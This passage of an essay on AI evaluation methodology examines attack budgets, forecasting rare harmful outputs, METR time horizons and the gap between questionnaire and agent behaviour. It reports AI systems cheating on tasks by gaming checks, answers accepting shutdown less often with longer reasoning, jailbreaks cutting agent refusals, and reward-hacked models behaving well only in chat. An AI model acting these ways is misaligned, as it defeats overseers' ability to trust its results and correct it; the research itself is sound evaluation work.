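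Black-box attacks can also succeed where white-box attacks fail. Many white-box attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the system's error. Some defences obscure the gradient without removing the inputs that fool the system. An attack that follows the gradient then fails, while a cruder attack that ignores it succeeds. Carlini and colleagues treat this as strong evidence that the defence has only blocked one way of searching for failures.

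Evaluators rarely know the true worst case, because it is usually too expensive to compute. Let a(s) be the success rate of the attack they actually ran at strength s, and r(s) the rate that a perfect attacker would achieve. A real attack can miss failures but, if the scoring is accurate, it cannot invent them, so a(s) ≤ r(s). For the positive form, a success rate of at least c at the weaker strength gives

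c ≤ a(s) ≤ r(s) ≤ r(t).

A successful attack proves the premise of the positive form, so the conclusion holds however poor the attack was. The negative form starts from a failed attack, with a(t) < c at the stronger strength. This does not prove its premise, because r(t) is still unknown and a better attack might have succeeded.

Maloyan (2026) draws the same conclusion about language models in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*. An attack success rate estimates vulnerability to a fixed family of attacks, so subtracting it from 1 gives an upper bound on robustness. If a system resisted 95% of attacks, its robustness is at most about 95%, though readers may easily take the figure as a minimum.

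A mathematical proof that no attack exists within the budget would supply the missing premise. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs where available, but note that the proofs usually apply only to a particular set of examples and often require a specially designed network. A proof about a thousand test images, for example, does not cover an image that a customer uploads later.

### What attack budgets show in practice

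Measured success rates mostly rise with the budget, with occasional small reversals. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four models that describe images in words. Targeted attacks aimed to make the model describe a particular unrelated image. Untargeted attacks succeeded if the description no longer matched the original image. The researchers used 1,000 source images and three budgets, and repeated each experiment four times. The table gives the average success rates in per cent.

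| Model | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.10 | Targeted, 0.20 | Untargeted, 0.05 | Untargeted, 0.10 | Untargeted, 0.20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2 | 20.9 | 25.0 | 93.7 | 97.7 | 97.5 |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.15 | 47.12 | 45.91 | 99.79 | 99.78 | 99.77 |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4 | 27.7 | 29.5 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 93.0 | 95.7 | 97.1 |

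Most of the drops are smaller than the variation between runs. FastVLM's drop from 99.8% to 99.4% is larger than that variation, but still tiny. The true worst case cannot have improved, because every altered image within the smaller budget was also within the larger one. One possible cause of the drop is the fixed limit of 50 search steps, since larger changes generally need more steps to optimise. Another is that the attack optimised the model's internal representation of the image, while a separate language model judged success from the descriptions.

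Evaluators can remove such drops without a better attack. If an altered image fools the model at 0.05, they can reuse it at 0.10 and 0.20 and count the most effective attack for each original image. The measured curve then cannot fall, except through randomness in the model's descriptions or the judge's verdicts. The attack at the largest budget is still no more thorough than before, so the model may be more vulnerable than the curve suggests.

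The two types of attack are also nearly nested, because an image that makes the model describe something unrelated has normally also stopped it from describing the original. Phi-3.5-Vision resisted about 98% of targeted attacks, yet at least 93% of untargeted attacks succeeded. A developer who tested only targeted attacks would have badly overestimated the model's resistance to an attacker who wanted any wrong description.

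A weak search can create the same false confidence even when the goal stays fixed. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that rank search results or grade chatbots' answers. In one attack, a program repeatedly edits an irrelevant passage until the model ranks it first. The smaller search kept 8 versions of the passage at each step, tried 8 variants of each, and stopped after at most 128 steps. The larger search kept 16 versions, tried 16 variants of each, and stopped after at most 512 steps. The larger search could therefore score up to 131,072 candidates, 16 times the smaller search's limit of 8,192.

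Special training seemed to make a search model much more resistant to simple character and word edits when tested with the smaller search for attacks, but much of that advantage disappeared with the larger one. Results for a moderately trained version help explain why. Under the larger search, training reduced the share of passages successfully attacked only from 99.7% to 94.8%, but it raised the average number of steps from 62.7 to 161. Training had slowed attacks but prevented few of them, and a search that stopped after 128 steps would probably have missed many of the slower ones. The delay may still help if real attackers have limited time or must pay for every query.

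Testing harder with one kind of attack also leaves other kinds untested. Tamber and colleagues trained a model that reorders search results to resist unrelated sentences inserted into passages. That attack's success rate fell from 21.1% to 0.2%, but the success rate of an attack that uses the gradient to swap words rose from 97.9% to 100%. Neither kind of attack contains the other, so the theorem doesn't imply that resistance to one carries over to the other. A condition that allowed both would contain each, so its worst case would be at least as bad as the worse of the two.

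Larger searches find better attacks even when existing ones are already strong. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines several attacks into one ensemble and scores how close the ensemble comes to optimal. For one defended model, the score rose from 96.97% to 98.54% when the query limit increased from 4,000 to 12,000. The gap left by the smaller search was small, but the evaluators would not have known its size from that search alone.

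The same work compares defences whose ranking reverses when attackers make larger changes to the input. This is compatible with the theorem, which applies to each system separately. Suppose attacks break defence A on 30% of images at the usual limit on changes and 70% at twice that limit, while the rates for defence B are 35% and 50%. Both defences fail more often at the larger limit, but A is better only at the usual one, so a buyer who chose A from the usual test could not infer that it would remain better against a stronger attacker.

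### Averages over a wider set

The theorem does not extend to the average failure rate over a larger set of inputs. Suppose the company tests ten suspicious requests and the coding agent cheats on four, a rate of 40%. The company then adds 90 ordinary requests, and the agent cheats on six of them. The larger set contains the smaller one, so its worst case is at least as bad, but the average failure rate has fallen to 10%.

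This matters because attackers, unlike most users, look for the worst input. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails on one input in a billion. A test of a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of detecting the problem, but an attacker might go straight to the input that triggers it. Predicting how often ordinary users will encounter such a failure over many queries requires a statistical forecast, which cannot be derived from set inclusion.

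A result about the true worst case supports a conclusion about averages, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. If no input in the larger set makes the agent cheat in more than 1% of sessions, no mixture of those inputs can have a higher average rate. This is the best argument for testing systems against a powerful attacker even when no attacker is expected. But the argument depends on knowing that no worse input exists, and a failed attack is only partial evidence of that.

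The stronger condition must also let the attacker actually use the options available in the weaker one. Carlini and colleagues think it almost certain that a classifier vulnerable to tiny pixel changes is vulnerable to more realistic attackers. They also point out that researchers often assume the attacker can alter the system's inputs directly. Someone who can only put a sticker on a road sign cannot set each pixel in a car's camera image. Although the sticker is a much larger change, this attacker's options do not include those in the laboratory test.

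### When extra resources make a system worse

Extra time and tools seem to fit the same theorem, with success in place of harm. The agent's options are all the plans it could carry out with its resources. More resources add plans and remove none, so the best available plan is at least as good as before. An ideal agent that can solve a problem in ten minutes can also solve it when given an hour, by following the same plan.

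A learned agent does not necessarily choose the best plan. Giving it more resources changes the input to its learned behaviour, and it may respond by choosing a worse plan than before. The theorem then holds only for what the agent could do, not for the plan it chooses.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found this problem with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They tested nine models on tasks designed to expose failures of long reasoning. In one set-up, they asked for more or less reasoning, using token limits (tokens are pieces of text) for some models and built-in effort levels for others. In another, they did not specify how much to reason, sampled five responses to each question, and ranked them from shortest to longest.

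One task hid a trivial question among irrelevant mathematics. For example, a prompt would mention an apple and an orange, add unrelated probabilities, and ask how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the distractions were code, its accuracy fell to about 80% when it was asked to reason for longer. When DeepSeek R1 chose how long to reason about prompts with five mathematical distractions, its accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest.

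Comparing naturally short and long responses to the same question does not prove that length caused the errors, since a model that makes a mistake early may keep writing because it is confused. The experiments with requested lengths avoid much of this problem, and their results were more mixed. On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 improved with more reasoning, then got worse, then recovered. In the natural set-up, all three models the paper examines in detail did worse on these puzzles as their responses grew longer. On the counting task with code, OpenAI's o3 improved with more requested reasoning, while Claude Opus 4 declined.

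Longer reasoning also made several models predict students' grades less accurately. Without worked examples, Claude Opus 4 gradually gave less weight to study hours, the best predictor, and more to weaker predictors such as sleep and stress. Adding examples of other students with their real grades largely corrected this. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on several ordinary arithmetic benchmarks. Their tasks are mostly artificial and their models date from 2025, so the effects may differ in size in newer systems in everyday use. The results still refute a general rule that longer reasoning never worsens performance.

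Adding material to a prompt does not make conditions nested, as another experiment by Gema and colleagues illustrates. They disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes. One prompt mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. When the prompt requested a particular reasoning length, adding irrelevant puzzles tended to raise accuracy, apparently because the models no longer recognised the paradox and answered the simple question. The longer prompt contained the text of the shorter one, but the models had to read all of it. An attacker who could choose whether to include the extra puzzles could still use the shorter prompt whenever it worked better.

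Extra reasoning can also change a model's answers to safety questions. On a set of questions about being switched off, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. The share for o3 rose from 72% to 76%, while DeepSeek R1's stayed at about 71–72%. Results on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy. These are answers to multiple-choice questions, so they are weak evidence about how an agent would act, but they don't support the idea that a longer time limit affects every model in the same predictable way.

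### Can more effort remove the reversals?

Defenders of nesting can reply that reversals come from poor search, and for attacks this is largely right. When a larger budget produces fewer successes, the evaluators can reuse the successful attacks from the smaller budget, and further search may find better ones. No measured reversal can count against the theorem, because the theorem concerns the best attack that exists. In practice, it is hard to know when to stop searching. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of search steps and checking that success does not increase, but a search can get stuck and level off before it has found everything.

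Evaluators can use a similar remedy for capability by running the agent with several time limits and counting a task as solved if the agent succeeds under any of them. A model that answers correctly with 1,024 tokens but fails with 16,384 then gets credit for the shorter attempt. This matters for inability arguments, because evaluators may give an agent generous resources and hope to infer from its failure that it would also fail with less. Given Gema and colleagues' results, that inference is unsafe unless the evaluators also test the smaller amounts.

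The same remedy, taking the best result over several settings, works less well for predicting ordinary use, because it measures what the system can do with help in choosing the setting, and real users may not have that help. A customer who gives the model a long limit receives the answer it produces with that limit, even if a shorter limit would have led to a better answer. Likewise, if an agent cheats only when it has certain tools, being able to ignore them does not make it honest in a session where it has them.

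Training can reduce some reversals. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes models that answer questions about sound. An untrained model's accuracy collapsed when it reasoned at greater length, and a conventionally trained model gained no clear benefit. When training rewarded good reasoning as well as correct answers, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of 76.5%. A version that also penalised needless reasoning reached 77.1% with only about 35–40 tokens. Reasoning past the best length still reduced accuracy, but by much less. Retraining also produces a different system, so it cannot justify an inference about the one the evaluators originally tested.

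The company could use nesting to test whether its coding agent resists hidden instructions, by letting testers reuse every earlier attack as they gain time and access. It could even nest deadlines by starting each session with a week left and tightening the limit until an hour remains. The share of sessions with cheating at any point would then be at least as high as the share with cheating in the first stage. But an emergency repair may begin with an hour left, and an agent that has already spent a week on the problem could behave quite differently from one that has just seen it.

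## The view that a fitted curve can carry results to stronger conditions

Nesting means that the worst case can't improve as test conditions get stronger, but it doesn't determine how much worse the worst case gets. A million users can provoke every failure that the first thousand of them can, but a developer can't infer from this whether the million will run into one failure or ten thousand. Some researchers try to answer that question by fitting a curve to results from the conditions they can test and extending it to stronger conditions that they can't.

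The company could fit such a curve to the results for its coding agent, which cheated in 5%, 10% and 20% of sessions at levels 1 to 3. Converting each rate p to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), gives −2.94, −2.20 and −1.39. These values rise in nearly equal steps, and a straight line fitted to them gives predicted cheating rates of 35% at level 4 and 54% at level 5.

A fitted curve can also extend a pass to stronger conditions, which the a fortiori argument alone cannot do. Suppose another agent cheats in 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4% of sessions at levels 1 to 3. The same kind of line gives a rate of about 1.6% at level 5. A company that tolerates cheating in up to 10% of sessions could then approve this agent for urgent repairs without testing it on one.

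An a fortiori argument assumes only the direction in which cheating changes as conditions get stronger, but the company's forecast also assumes the shape of the curve. The first invented agent cheats in 35% of sessions at level 4 and 55% at level 5, almost exactly as the line predicts. The second agent gets the same forecast because it has the same results at levels 1 to 3, but it cheats in 12% of sessions at level 4 and 6% at level 5.

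### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A test of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses, because (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905. In a million uses, the same failure should happen about 100 times. A developer whose test finds no failures can't extrapolate from the failure counts, because they are all zero and show no trend.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each query is to cause a failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query might get a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. The *elicitation probability* p of a query is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Queries differ in p even when none has yet produced a failure, and the researchers extrapolate from the highest values.

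They first turn each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p but has no upper limit, so a line fitted to scores can never predict a probability above 100%. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the highest of many random draws tends under fairly general conditions towards one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that the relevant one is the Gumbel distribution. The share of a Gumbel distribution above ψ is 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(ψ − μ)/g) and the constants μ and g set its position and width. For high scores ε is small, and 1 − e^(−ε) is then almost exactly ε. Taking logarithms gives a straight line,

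log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

with a = −1/g and b = μ/g. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in n exceeds the score at which S = 1/n, so they set log(1/n) = aψ + b and solve for the score:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The formula p = e^(−e^(−ψ)) turns this back into a probability, which serves as the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

Suppose that one in 100 of the company's test requests has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the agent delete a backup, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. The line through these two points has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4, and each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −log p by three quarters. The forecast chance of deletion for the riskiest request is therefore 10^−2.25 among 10,000 requests, 10^−1.69 among 100,000 and 10^−1.27, or about 5%, among a million. If log p instead rose by the same amount with each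 tenfold increase in requests, the curve would fit the same two test points exactly but reach 100% at a million requests.

Ten points constrain the curve's shape better than two, but they still cover only a small part of the range. Jones and colleagues justify their choice of curve partly by analogy with the regular improvement of language models during training, so the main evidence for it has to come from experiments.

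The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, made forecasts from small subsets, and compared them with the results from much larger subsets. In another experiment, they used about 100,000 system prompts to give a model different jobs and personalities. The model failed if it chose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as resisting a shutdown. They made forecasts by fitting a line to the top ten scores in the test and, for comparison, by fitting a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

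| Forecast | Queries in the test | Queries forecast | Error, line through top ten | Error, bell curve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability for the riskiest dangerous query | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of dangerous queries above a set probability | 100–1,000 | any number | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one dangerous output | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Probability for the riskiest system prompt | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

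The choice of shape clearly matters, since both methods started from the same scores. An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest dangerous query were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A developer relying on one such forecast would probably be roughly right but might be very wrong. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so they erred more often on the side of caution.

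Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but doesn't count any other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and searched them for a telling keyword. In cases where the riskiest query passed 50% only in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

No forecast in the study reached more than about three orders of magnitude beyond its test. Jones and colleagues argue that billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from a thousand queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked forecasts over the last three.

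Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that forecasts can fail much closer to the test conditions. They applied the method to real user messages marked as toxic and counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, a line fitted to the top 50 of 250 messages gave a forecast 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for another 2,050 messages, only about eight times as many.

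Their analysis divides the forecast's error into parts. With the usual way of estimating how rare each score is, chance variation in which queries land in the test tends to make the forecast too high. If the true tail bends away from a straight line, the forecast can err in either direction. The most serious error arises when the test lacks a rare kind of query, which makes the forecast too low. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A set of 891 prompts usually contained at least one of these attacks, but a test of 44 usually contained none. Even a careful fit to the ordinary prompts could not show how the model would respond to the attacks.

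In the same experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasting from weaker to stronger attacks. When they took the test prompts only from the mildest family and forecast the results for the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They propose fine-tuning the model until the forecast works. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their main experiments, but the improved forecast applies only to the retrained model.

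Better measurements of each query's risk would also help. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to obtain them. The researchers alter the internal activations of a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from that copy, and then correct for the alteration. If q(x) is the altered copy's probability of giving answer x and p(x) is the original model's, each harmful answer counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure. Suppose half the altered copy's answers are harmful and the original model is 1/5,000 as likely to give each of them. The estimate is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of about that size. The correction assumes no curve, but it requires access to the model's weights.

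Their results show how little a single answer per query reveals. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, using its most likely words. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. Wording also had a large effect. For one request to Phi-4, the probability of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion, but for the riskiest of 25 ordinary paraphrases it was 0.15%. A test set with one wording per request could therefore lack the "rare kind of query" that makes a forecast fail, even if it covers every topic.

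Angell and colleagues used 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the worst case among the remaining 70%, and the predictions were close. This is encouraging, but the test was undemanding because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first, and a random split would usually have put paraphrases of the same request in both.

### Tasks too long to test

Fitted curves are better known from measurements of how long a task an AI agent can complete. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks, records how long they take, and then runs agents on the same tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fit each agent's results with the curve

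P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's *50% time horizon* (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how quickly success declines. This is the item response formula with log₂ h as the agent's ability and log₂ t as the task's difficulty. The horizon measures difficulty, not the agent's own working time, which is usually much shorter.

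METR's original estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, put 50% success at 4 hours 49 minutes and 80% success at 27 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve. Going from 27 minutes to 289 is log₂(289/27) ≈ 3.42 doublings. Over that distance the odds of success fall from 4 to 1 to even, so the log-odds fall by log 4 ≈ 1.386, and β = 1.386/3.42 ≈ 0.405. Each doubling of the task length therefore multiplies the odds by e^(−0.405), or about two thirds. Sixteen hours, or 960 minutes, is another log₂(960/289) ≈ 1.73 doublings away, which gives

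P(success at 16 hours) = σ(−0.405 × 1.73) ≈ 0.33.

The a fortiori argument uses only the 50% result and the assumption that success never rises with task length, so it could show only that success at 16 hours is at most 50%.

The 33% is an average over tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who needs a particular 16-hour task done would learn little from the average without knowing which of these groups it belongs to.

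If the curve for Opus 4.5 is extended to shorter tasks, it oddly predicts 99% success only on tasks that a person finishes in about seven seconds. To reach 99%, the log-odds must rise by about 4.6 from the 50% point, which takes more than eleven halvings of task length. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and would depend heavily on methodological choices and on any broken tasks in the set. The fit therefore gives little guidance to a company that needs a very reliable agent.

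In May 2026, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long. The shortage of long tasks was worse before METR expanded the suite, which raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The forum user shash42 (2025) pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that the original suite also had few mid-length tasks, with only 14 of between one and four hours. When an agent succeeds at almost everything in the suite, its few failures determine where the curve crosses 50%, and that crossing may lie beyond the longest task.

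The result can be unstable, as it was for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. METR (2026) reports a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) if those attempts count as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Discarding them gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) but leaves several informative long tasks without any data. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 23 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs and differ only in how the cheating attempts are treated.

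Smaller modelling choices also move the curve. The recorded human times are uncertain, and METR (2026), in a note on modelling assumptions, suggests that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. METR stresses that both figures are very uncertain. As an illustration, applying them to Opus 4.5 would move its 50% horizon to 202 minutes and its 80% horizon to 32 minutes, and would reduce the implied success rate at 16 hours from 33% to 24%.

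In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question whether the fitted line should be straight. They reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 agents with a curve that can bend, and estimated how difficult each task was for the agents as a group. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both gains are tenfold. For six agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the bent curve gave substantially different estimates, some of them outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest agents, the bent and straight curves nearly coincide.

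This gives fairly good support to the horizons estimated for recent agents within the tested range, but not to extrapolation beyond it. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the line to continue for longer tasks, and it might flatten or steepen again beyond a day. If difficulty stopped rising at eight hours, an agent that succeeded on 40% of eight-hour tasks would also succeed on about 40% of 16-hour tasks. Their analysis also does not test the a fortiori assumption, because they, like METR, require success to fall as human time rises.

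The scale must also predict success on the tasks being forecast. METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because agents see poorly. On another set of software jobs, price didn't correlate with a model's success, even though it should have been a decent proxy for an engineer's hours. A developer could fit a curve to such data, but its slope would have little to do with how difficult the tasks are for the agent.

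### When the mechanism changes

Engineers face the same problem in accelerated life testing. To estimate how long a component will last, they run it at high temperature or voltage until it fails, fit a model of how lifetime depends on stress, and extrapolate to ordinary use. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2007) advises that the test must produce the same kind of failure as ordinary use, and warns that different failure mechanisms may speed up at different rates. Suppose a component's insulation fails after 100 hours in a hot oven and its solder joints after 1,000. Every component in the test fails through its insulation, so the engineers never see a joint fail. At room temperature the insulation lasts 100,000 hours, but the joints, which heat affects less, last only 20,000. Even a perfect model of the insulation would overestimate the component's life fivefold.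 The review also recommends keeping the extrapolation as short as possible and checking the data for departures from the assumed model.

The coding agent might also have two mechanisms for cheating. With a week left, it may have time to search for ways round a failing check, and with an hour left, it may be tempted to take the first shortcut it sees. The rates of these two kinds of cheating need not change together. A very harsh test could also hide cheating, just as the oven hid the weak joints. If threats of shutdown make an agent abandon the repair at once, it never reaches the check it might have edited.

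Critics of extrapolation can accept that a curve fits well and still reject its forecast. The curve reflects only the mechanisms at work within the tested range. If the tests cover strength levels 1 to 3, their results contain no evidence of a mechanism that appears only at level 4.

Defenders can reply by testing their assumption about the curve's shape. They can hold out the strongest levels they have tested, fit the curve to the rest and check whether it predicts the held-out results. Jones and colleagues did this by forecasting for far more queries than they had used to fit the line, and a similar check by Schwarzer and Niekum found errors on toxic messages. Nguyen and Fithian held out whole families of tasks, which is a good test of their curve between 2 minutes and 30 hours. But they did not hold out the longest tasks, so their success does not show that a curve fitted to short tasks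 would have predicted results on long ones.

The company could fit a line to levels 1 and 2 and use it to forecast level 3. The forecast would be 19%, close to the measured rate of 20%, but both invented agents would pass this check. A held-out result at level 4 would distinguish them, because the line through levels 1 to 3 predicts 35% there and the second agent cheats in only 12% of sessions. To get that result, the company would need a safe way to stage a repair that is due within a day.

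## The view that a system must be tested under the conditions it will meet

A safely staged repair would still differ from a live outage, and the agent might behave differently in each. Some researchers therefore distrust extrapolation from convenient tests and want evaluators to test AI systems under the conditions they will meet, or as close to them as safety allows. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue for this view in detail. They criticise questionnaires, which describe a situation in a few lines and ask a model what it would do or what would be right. In one of their examples, the model is a babysitter who must choose between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. They argue that good answers to such questions are very weak evidence of what an agent built on the same model will do.

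### Two assumptions and four differences

Concluding from a questionnaire that a model is safe requires two assumptions. *Scaffold-generalization* means that a model's answers about a situation match its behaviour there once a scaffold has turned it into an agent. *Situation-generalization* means that its behaviour in some real situations carries over to the others it will face. Suppose the company asks the bare model whether it would edit a failing check with an hour left, and it answers no. To infer that the agent will stay honest in live outages, the company must assume that this answer predicts what the agent would do in the outage described, and that the agent's behaviour in that outage predicts its behaviour in others.

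Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on scaffold-generalization, which they consider neglected. They compare the inputs, outputs, interaction and internal processing of a model answering a question with those of an agent taking actions.

A questionnaire usually makes the moral issue obvious, whereas an agent may have to notice it in a colleague's email, as in the example of the model due for replacement. Since even trivial changes in wording can alter a model's answers, a completely different form of input could easily change its behaviour.

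A model answering a questionnaire typically chooses from a short list of answers, while an agent builds its actions from small steps, such as opening a file or running a command, and each step may look harmless. Tools also change what a model can do. In one experiment that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite, a model with tools answered 27.3% of a set of time-related questions correctly, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without tools.

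Most questionnaires end after one answer, but an agent sees the results of its actions and adapts to them. Mistakes and an attacker's influence can both accumulate. An attack that escalated gradually over a conversation succeeded against GPT-4 in 56% of cases, more often than other attacks.

A scaffold also changes how the model processes information by prompting it to plan, storing notes for it and breaking tasks into parts. One simple scaffold raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%.

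Most of these experiments measured capability, and the models they tested are now old. The results show that scaffolds and longer interactions can change how a model behaves, but not that they generally make the model less safe.

### Differences of kind

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider two ways a questionnaire might work despite these differences. First, reading about a situation might put the model in the same internal state as being in it, and so produce the same response. They think this is unlikely, given how much small changes of wording can matter. Second, the model might predict its own behaviour as an agent. It would then have to know how it behaves with a scaffold and report this truthfully. Its initial training gives it little chance to learn how it behaves, because the training text contains no record of its own behaviour.

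*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' reports about themselves with what they wrote. The questionnaire asked about habits such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers, and 151 people rated samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the reports and the ratings was 0.09, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. For verbosity, the correlation was higher, at 0.40. The self-reports were poor even though the models were only writing text, without the added difficulty of a scaffold.

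People's answers about hypothetical situations also differ from their behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a study in which answers to trolley-style dilemmas did not predict what people did when they faced a real one. In another study, people's answers matched their behaviour less closely when the description gave less context.

The argument also casts doubt on extrapolating from one test of an agent to another. A learned system's behaviour depends on which learned patterns its inputs trigger, so a change of conditions can replace one kind of behaviour with another instead of making the same behaviour more or less frequent.

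For example, suppose the coding agent treats some repairs as routine, and tries to make every check pass. It treats others as emergencies, and restores the last working version and calls an engineer. Let w(s) be the share of sessions at level s that it treats as routine, and let r₁(s) and r₂(s) be its cheating rates in routine and emergency sessions. Its overall cheating rate is

p(s) = w(s) · r₁(s) + (1 − w(s)) · r₂(s).

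At level 3, say, the agent treats 90% of repairs as routine and the rest as emergencies. It cheats in 22% of the routine repairs and 2% of the emergencies, so its overall rate is 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 20%. At level 5 the rates rise to 33% and 3%, but the agent now treats only 10% of repairs as routine, so the overall rate is 0.1 × 0.33 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 6%. The cheating rate rises by half in both kinds of repair, yet the overall rate falls by more than two thirds. The second invented agent has the same overall rates.

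An a fortiori argument or a fitted curve could work within either kind of session but fail across the switch between them. If the wording of the request, the available tools and the tone of recent messages can also trigger the switch, the company cannot find where the switch happens by ranking tests on deadline alone.

This example shows only that such a reversal is possible. If the company can tell from the logs how the agent treated each repair, it could measure a separate curve for each kind of treatment and estimate how often each occurs in live outages. Differences of kind make extrapolation harder, but they rule it out only when evaluators cannot identify the kinds or have never observed one of them.

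### What happens when a chat model gets tools

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of chat and agents, but it is now dated. It gave agents explicitly malicious tasks, such as finding a forger on the dark web and ordering a fake passport by email. The benchmark has 110 basic tasks in 11 categories, and its tools are harmless imitations. For comparison, the researchers wrote similar requests that a chatbot could answer in a single reply. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused, with and without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat refusals).

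| Model | Chat | Agent | Chat, jailbreak | Agent, jailbreak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 50.0 | 31.8 | 9.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.6 | 81.8 | 72.7 | 90.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.2 | 86.4 | 100 | 68.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.5 | 88.6 | 72.7 | 29.5 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, the model refused less often as an agent than in chat. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku under the jailbreak. The chat and agent requests were similar but not identical, so some of the difference may come from the requests.

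Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that developers may have focused on chat when training models to refuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make the same point about alignment training in general, which they say mostly compares short text answers and so resembles a questionnaire more than an agent's work. They cite an Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), in which researchers applied standard training from human feedback to a misaligned model. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. This is a particular problem for extrapolating from chat, because the training improved the test result without a matching improvement in the behaviour that evaluators wanted to predict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary, since it is unclear how large the gap generally is.

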